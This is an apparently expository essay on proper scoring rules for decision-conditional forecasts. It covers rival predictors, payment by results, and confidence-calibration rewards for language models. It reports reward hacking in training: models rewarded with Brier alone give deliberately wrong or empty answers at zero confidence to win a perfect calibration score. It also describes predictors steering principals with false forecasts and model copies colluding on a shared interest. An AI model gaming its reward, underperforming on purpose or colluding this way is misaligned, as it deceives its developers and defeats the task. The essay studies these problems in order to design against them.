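The experiment supports the general idea more than the main theorem. The theorem concerns a principal who always takes the best-looking action, whereas the experiment's principal chooses by softmax and so occasionally tests every action, which already discourages some lies. The training also made steering easy to learn because it calculated exactly how each forecast would affect the choice. Hudson acknowledges that the environment is a toy and calls for tests in a more complex one, preferably with real data.

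### When one predictor knows more

The most important assumption is that the predictors know the same things. If they don't, a rival is just another faulty benchmark. Suppose A knows that action 2 succeeds 25 percent of the time, but B sincerely believes the chance is 5 percent. If A claims slightly more than 50 percent, the principal takes action 2. A's forecast is badly wrong, with an expected log score of −0.693, but B's is worse, at −0.787. A gains 0.094 points relative to B and halves the principal's chance of success. With these two actions, A gains by lying whenever B puts action 2's chance of success below about 8 percent.

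A further problem arises when the principal believes the most favorable forecast. Suppose B sincerely believes that action 2 succeeds 60 percent of the time. The principal takes it, and A, who honestly reports 25 percent, expects to gain 0.253 points from B's mistake. A therefore has no reason to steer the principal away from action 2 by exaggerating the merits of action 1.

Averaging the forecasts would correct B's mistake if A stayed honest, since the averages would be 50 percent for action 1 and 42.5 percent for action 2. But A could report 34 percent for action 1, which would lower that action's average to 42 percent, and collect the same 0.253 points. The principal would take action 2, so nobody would check A's false forecast for action 1.

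Hudson replies that under either rule, the choice should still be nearly optimal when the forecasts contain a little noise. The 8 percent example is consistent with this, because B's error has to be large before A can gain. Hudson also replies that unequal knowledge matters less when both predictors are the same model. The dropout experiment gives some evidence for this, since its two forecasts did differ, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen between two separately trained systems if one were consistently better on some subjects. A similar difficulty affects markets that pay traders without ever observing the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that those markets are truthful only if the traders start from the same prior beliefs.

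When the two forecasters are copies of one model, each has a reason to be honest if it treats the other's report as fixed. But if it assumes the other will make the same report, it expects a score of zero whatever it forecasts, and so has no reason to be honest.

Two copies might also share an outside interest. If both want the principal to take action 2, both can report just under 25 percent for action 1. Each could then gain about 0.144 points on the log rule by reporting truthfully instead, but neither will if the interest is worth more than that to each of them. If the principal knew how large the interest was, it could multiply all the payments by enough to outweigh it.

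The scheme also covers only influence that works through forecasts. A predictor that could act on the world directly would gain by making its rivals' forecasts wrong. Someone who had privately bet against the consensus on an election, for example, could profit by persuading the favorite to withdraw.

### Whether rivals are needed

An older approach pays the expert according to how good the outcome is for the principal. Hudson cites a 2020 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which the expert chooses the action and receives a share of the resulting value. Hudson objects that the principal would have to put a value on outcomes, and that an outcome might change the principal's values or its ability to report them. The forecasts can also be useful in themselves.

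An advantage of payment by results is that the principal has to value only the outcome it gets, after seeing it. Under Hudson's scheme, the principal has to compare whole probability distributions for outcomes that may never happen. A person is more likely to misjudge a forecast that describes thousands of possible outcomes than a single result, and a predictor may learn which descriptions people find attractive.

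Two predictors could also divide the work. One recommends an action, and the principal pays it according to the result. The other forecasts the outcome of the recommended action under an ordinary proper score. The recommender gains nothing from a predictable outcome, and the forecaster reports only after the action is chosen, so neither has a reason to favour actions with predictable outcomes. Unlike Hudson's scheme, this arrangement keeps both predictors honest even if they know different things, but the principal gets no forecasts for the other actions.

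Hudson's scheme can serve a wider range of principals than payment by results, which works for someone who wants the highest average value. A pension fund might instead compare investments by how much it would lose in the worst 5 percent of cases. That measure depends on the whole distribution and is not an average over outcomes, so the fund could not turn its preference into a payment for each result. But it could rank two rivals' forecasts by that measure and take the best.

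## Language models scored on confidence in their own answers

Rewarding outcomes is easiest when there are only two, as when a language model's answer to a question is either right or wrong. A developer who trains a model to answer questions often has a list of the correct answers, and can ask the model to state its confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right. The answer is the model's action, whether it is right is the outcome, and the confidence is an action-conditional forecast that the developer can score.

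In the earlier cases the principal chose the action, so a predictor usually needed a false forecast to steer the choice. A language model chooses its own answer, so it can steer the outcome with honest forecasts. Suppose its best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the developer rewards it with the single-term Brier score, −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the model honestly reports 0.6, its expected score is 0.6 × −0.16 + 0.4 × −0.36 = −0.24. If it instead gives a useless answer that it knows is wrong and reports zero confidence, its forecast is perfectly accurate and it scores 0, the highest possible score.

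An option that is sure to fail is therefore on every language model's menu, because the model can always write nonsense.

### A bonus for being right

Now suppose the developer adds 1 point for each right answer. The reward becomes

right: 1 − (1 − p)²

wrong: −p²

If the answer has a chance q of being right, an honest report has an expected Brier score of −q(1 − q), and the bonus adds q. The expected total is q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises as q goes from 0 to 1. The expected score is now 0.36 for the honest 60 percent answer and still 0 for the deliberately wrong one. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

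Damani, Puri and colleagues proved this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and trained models with the reward. Othman and Sandholm had introduced the same formula in 2010 as their asymmetric rule, for a principal who follows the max rule. In their example, action 1 succeeds 50 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 25 percent. The expected score is 0.25 for honest reports and 0.0625 for the lie that gets action 2 chosen.

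They require such a rule to score success higher than failure, whatever the report. By the tangent formula, the score for success minus the score for failure is G'(p), the slope of G, so success scores higher exactly where G is rising. In the formula above, this difference is 2p, which is positive for every report except zero.

### The smallest bonus that works

G is convex, so its slope is lowest at p = 0 and the developer only needs to check the rewards there. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check is also enough when the bonus varies with the stated confidence, provided the reward as a whole is proper.

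At zero confidence, the single-term Brier score gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, so the smallest sufficient bonus is 1. For the two-term version in most of the earlier tables, it is 2. The spherical score gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its smallest sufficient bonus is also 1. The log score gives 0 for a wrong answer and minus infinity for a right one, so no finite bonus is sufficient.

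With a bonus of w for a correct answer, the slope of the expected log reward is ln(q/(1 − q)) + w, where q is the probability that the answer is right. The slope is negative when q is below 1/(1 + e^w), so between two answers in that range, the one less likely to be right has the higher expected reward. Deliberately answering wrong has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt over a wider range of q, because certain failure has a reward of 0 and an honest attempt can have a negative expected reward even where the slope is positive.

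| Bonus added to the log score | Less likely answer pays more below | Deliberately wrong answer pays more below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 65% |
| 2 | 12% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The developer can make the log score work by setting a minimum confidence. At a minimum of 1 percent, a right answer scores ln 99, or about 4.6, points less than a wrong one, so a bonus of 4.6 for right answers is enough. Tan and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1/203, which needs a bonus of ln 202, or about 5.3.

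A smaller bonus for correct answers can work if the developer limits which answers the model can give. Suppose a question accepts only "true" or "false", and the two answers have probabilities q and 1 − q of being correct. Under a symmetric scoring rule, a model that reports its confidence honestly has the same expected score whichever answer it gives. Any bonus above zero then makes the more likely answer the better choice.

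### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and the well-rewarded ones become more common. One set of 20,000 questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

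| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on paragraphs | right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | bonus plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | bonus plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar tests, after training on paragraphs | right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | bonus plus Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |

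The bonus-plus-Brier reward reduced accuracy by almost nothing and made the confidences far more informative. The model rewarded only for right answers reported at least 90 percent confidence on nearly everything. But the gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the researchers say the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The loophole also appeared in practice. When a model already trained for accuracy was rewarded with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its calibration error was 0.00, the best of any model in the comparison. When the Brier reward applied only to the part of the response that states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) likewise uses a log score to train a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already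 given, so the score can't influence the answer.

The log score with a bonus of 1 gave mixed results. Damani and colleagues tested it on a guessing game in which one of five options comes up, with unknown probabilities, and the model sees at most five earlier draws. The best guess rarely has a 65 percent chance of being right, and the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every round. A model trained with the Brier version guessed properly and was right 34.4 percent of the time. On the questions about paragraphs, the model trained with the log version reached 59.5 percent accuracy and showed no sign of giving up. But that test left all the necessary paragraphs in place, so it contained few of the questions on which giving up has the biggest advantage.

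Tan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model and sorted the questions by difficulty. One of their rewards counts the Brier penalty twice, which is the same as halving the bonus. Under this reward, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than a real attempt when the attempt has less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

| Reward | Deliberately wrong answer pays more below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
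|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Bonus of 1 plus log | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Bonus of 1 plus double Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Bonus of 1 plus Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The three right-hand columns give accuracy. The model gave up more often where the incentive was stronger, and proportionally more often on harder questions, sometimes writing "Unknown" with zero confidence. But an incentive does not always produce this behavior. The double Brier penalty barely changed the model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, even on hard problems that it got right only a third of the time, but drove accuracy to zero on another set. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model tries, which may be why some models never found the loophole. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when the behavior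 appears to later work.

### Weak rewards for unlikely answers

A bonus of exactly 1 removes the reward for being wrong but leaves little reward for improving a poor answer. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both score 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as search, calls this a "safe failure" loophole and proposes a reward under which the least confident right answer always scores higher than the least confident wrong one.

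If the developer rewards only right answers, raising an answer's chance of being right from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.05 to the expected reward. If the expected reward is q², where q is that chance, the same improvement adds only 0.0075. Giving the Brier penalty a weight of one third, which *The Confidence Dichotomy* also tried, increases the gain to 0.036. However, this weakens the incentive to state confidence accurately, because each misreport lowers the expected reward by only a third as much.

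Tan and colleagues found that most of the rewards that pass their check led to about the same accuracy as rewarding right answers alone. The main exception was a reward whose slope near zero is half that of q². On one set of mathematics problems, it cut accuracy on easy problems from 53 to 33 percent, although it never gave the model a reason to be wrong on purpose. A positive but very small slope may therefore be too weak for training to follow.

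Some developers avoid numerical confidence and let the model abstain instead. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q − λ(1 − q), so the model should answer when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 percent when λ is 1 and 90 percent when λ is 9. The model learns only whether its probability of being right is above or below the threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a version with a threshold of 50 percent and found a calibration error of 0.31, against 0.03 for the bonus-plus-Brier reward.

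*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over all the thresholds, which gives the bonus plus the single-term Brier score, the same reward that *RL-ARC* (2026) uses.

The average over thresholds amounts to selling the model shares in its own answer. Each share pays 1 if the answer is right, and the model may buy up to two shares at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it buys. A model that assigns its answer a 60 percent chance of being right buys until the price reaches 0.6, which gives it 1.2 shares for a total of 0.36. It gains 0.84 if the answer is right and loses 0.36 if it is wrong, the same scores the formula gives for a report of 60 percent. The number of shares it buys reveals its confidence, and because the shares pay only if the answer is right, the model also has an incentive to answer correctly.

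### Selling shares in the principal's project

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every good payment scheme in their setting works like a sale of shares. An expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, the principal follows the recommendation, and the payment depends on the forecast and the outcome. The principal assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and wants the action with the highest expected utility.

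If the expert reports an expected utility of m and the principal ends up with y, the payment must have the form

F(m) + F'(m)(y − m),

where F is convex and never falls as m rises. The slope F'(m) is the number of shares the expert holds. Choosing F(m) = m² gives 2my − m², and if y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is Othman and Sandholm's rule again.

The expected payment doesn't depend on how predictable the outcome is. In the earlier example, one campaign sells an average of 120 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the other sells an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 2. With sales counted in hundreds, honest recommendations of these campaigns have expected payments of 1.44 and 0.64, whatever the standard deviations.

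Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment scheme gives an expert reason to recommend the best option, it can't also give a positive incentive to be truthful about anything in the outcome forecast except its expected utility. Suppose two campaigns are equally valuable on average, but the expert earns more for an honest forecast of one than of the other. If the firm very slightly improves the campaign that pays the expert less, it becomes the better choice, but the expert still earns more by recommending the other. To prevent this, G, the expert's expected payment for an honest forecast, must be equal for all forecasts with the same average value. G is then flat along any line between such forecasts, and so is the tangent that sets the expert's payment. The expert therefore loses nothing by giving a false forecast with the right average, as long as it doesn't rule out something that could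 happen.

With only two outcomes, the average value determines the probability of each, so the reward for language models can elicit a full forecast. With three or more, the average doesn't determine the probabilities, and the same kind of reward can't elicit a full forecast. The principal can still use an ordinary Brier score for anything the chosen action doesn't affect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principal makes a private observation before acting, so the expert can forecast that observation under an ordinary score.

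With several experts, the principal must not let any of them bet against the project. Suppose a first expert has reported an expected utility of 0.8, a second expert believes the figure is 0.6, and the principal pays the second the difference between their scores. The second expert then receives 0.28 − 0.4y, where y is the project's actual utility, so it earns more when the project does worse. It expects 0.04 if the principal takes the best action, and 0.20 if it can persuade the principal to take an action with an expected utility of only 0.2. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore rule out short-selling, meaning any position that pays off when the project does badly.

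### Principals who don't maximize an average

Chen and colleagues also study an expert who only recommends an action. They show that the expert can have an incentive to name the principal's favorite action if and only if the principal's preferences have a convex weak utility representation. Roughly, this means that some convex function of the outcome distribution is always higher for a distribution the principal prefers. The principal doesn't need to randomize. The condition makes sense because an honest expert's expected payment is a convex function of the distribution, and the expert recommends whichever action makes that payment highest.

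An average value meets the condition, and so do some other preferences. The pension fund that ranks investments by their average result in the worst 5 percent of cases could ask the expert for a recommendation and a threshold t, then pay t minus 20 times any shortfall of the result below t. The expert's best threshold is the level that the investment falls below 5 percent of the time, and the expected payment then equals the average result in those worst cases. The payment can express the fund's preference because it depends on the expert's report as well as the result.

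The scheme doesn't work for someone who wants suspense, such as a sports league that prefers an evenly matched game to a game that one side is certain to win. A convex function can't be higher at the middle of a line segment than at both ends, so no payment of this kind would get an expert to recommend the close game.

### Adding a small accuracy score

Boeken and colleagues show how to elicit full forecasts again. They prove that paying the expert the principal's utility becomes strictly proper if the principal adds a suitably scaled, strictly proper score. The scale matters because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer showed, any reward for accuracy can tip the choice between two actions of nearly equal value.

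In the example from the section on sales figures, the mailing sells 50.5 units on average and the all-or-nothing bid sells 50, but the bid's expected log score is 1.609 higher. To keep the expert honest, the firm would have to give a bonus of more than 3.2 points for each unit sold. If the averages differed by only 0.05 units, the bonus would have to be more than 32 points per unit, so no single rate works for every menu. With a yes-or-no outcome, one bonus can cover every menu if the slope of G has a lower limit, because two actions with nearly equal chances of success also have nearly equal values of G.

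The principal can still keep its loss small if it rewards the expert with the utility plus a small multiple, ε, of an accuracy score. The expert then chooses the action with the highest total, and that action's utility falls short of the best by at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest expected scores for honest forecasts. With the Brier score, this difference is always less than 1, so at ε = 0.01 the principal loses less than 0.01 units of utility, however many outcomes there are. With a log score and a million outcomes, the difference is 13.8, so the principal could lose 0.14 at the same ε.

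### Experts with interests of their own

A share in the project gives the expert a stake that the principal has chosen, but the expert may also have a stake that the principal doesn't want it to have. In the running example of *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a mayor asks a forecaster for the chance of rain and then decides whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster.

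Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the chance of rain is 40 percent or more, and the forecaster values that choice at 0.1 points. If the forecaster believes the chance is 35 percent, reporting 40 lowers its expected Brier score by only 0.005, so it reports 40. Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, a reward that adds up to an ordinary proper score when combined with the forecaster's own benefit. Here the mayor could add 0.1 points to the forecaster's score whenever the ceremony is in the park.

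The principal has to know how much the expert cares. If the mayor's estimate is too low by 0.02 points, the forecaster will still lie when its belief is less than 10 percentage points below the threshold, because a larger lie would lose more than 0.02 in accuracy. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind on how far the expert's report will stray from its belief and how much the principal can lose. These limits are tighter when G curves more sharply near the principal's thresholds. Like McCarthy's weatherman, the expert in this model has no predictable option to steer towards.

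### When the principal can't state its utility

Hudson objects that payment by results requires the principal to put a value on outcomes. This objection is weak when a language model answers questions from a list, because the developer already has the correct answers. Even then, Tan and colleagues note that automatic graders make mistakes, which can carry over into the model's confidence, and that their own theory treats every answer as entirely right or entirely wrong.

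Small errors in the stated utility do limited damage. If the principal's stated utility for every outcome is within 5 points of the true value on a scale of 100, the recommended action is at most 10 points worse than the best one, because the average value of each action is off by at most 5. Accuracy scoring has no such bound. A principal with a rough idea of what it wants is therefore better off paying according to that rough utility than paying for accuracy.

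The objection is much stronger when the stated utility leaves something out altogether. A firm that pays an expert according to this year's sales may get a campaign that misleads its customers, and nothing limits how much that harms the firm later. The better the expert is at finding actions with high stated utility, the more likely it is to find one like this.

Suppose a language model must recommend one of two doses. One has a 55 percent chance of being the right answer but is dangerous if wrong, while the other has a 50 percent chance and is harmless if wrong. The bonus-plus-Brier reward has an expected value of 0.3025 for the dangerous dose and 0.25 for the safe one, so the model recommends the dangerous one. The developer could instead value a right answer at 1, a harmless error at 0.5 and a dangerous error at 0. The expected utilities are then 0.55 and 0.75, and a model rewarded with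 2my − m² would recommend the safe dose.

The patient would then learn less from the model's report. An expected utility of 0.75 could mean either an even chance of a right answer and a harmless error or a 25 percent chance of a dangerous error. To find out which, the developer could score the model on the utility plus a Brier score on all three outcomes, weighted by 0.01. The model would then maximize its expected score by stating each probability truthfully, and the expected utility of the dose it recommended would be less than 0.01 below that of the best dose.
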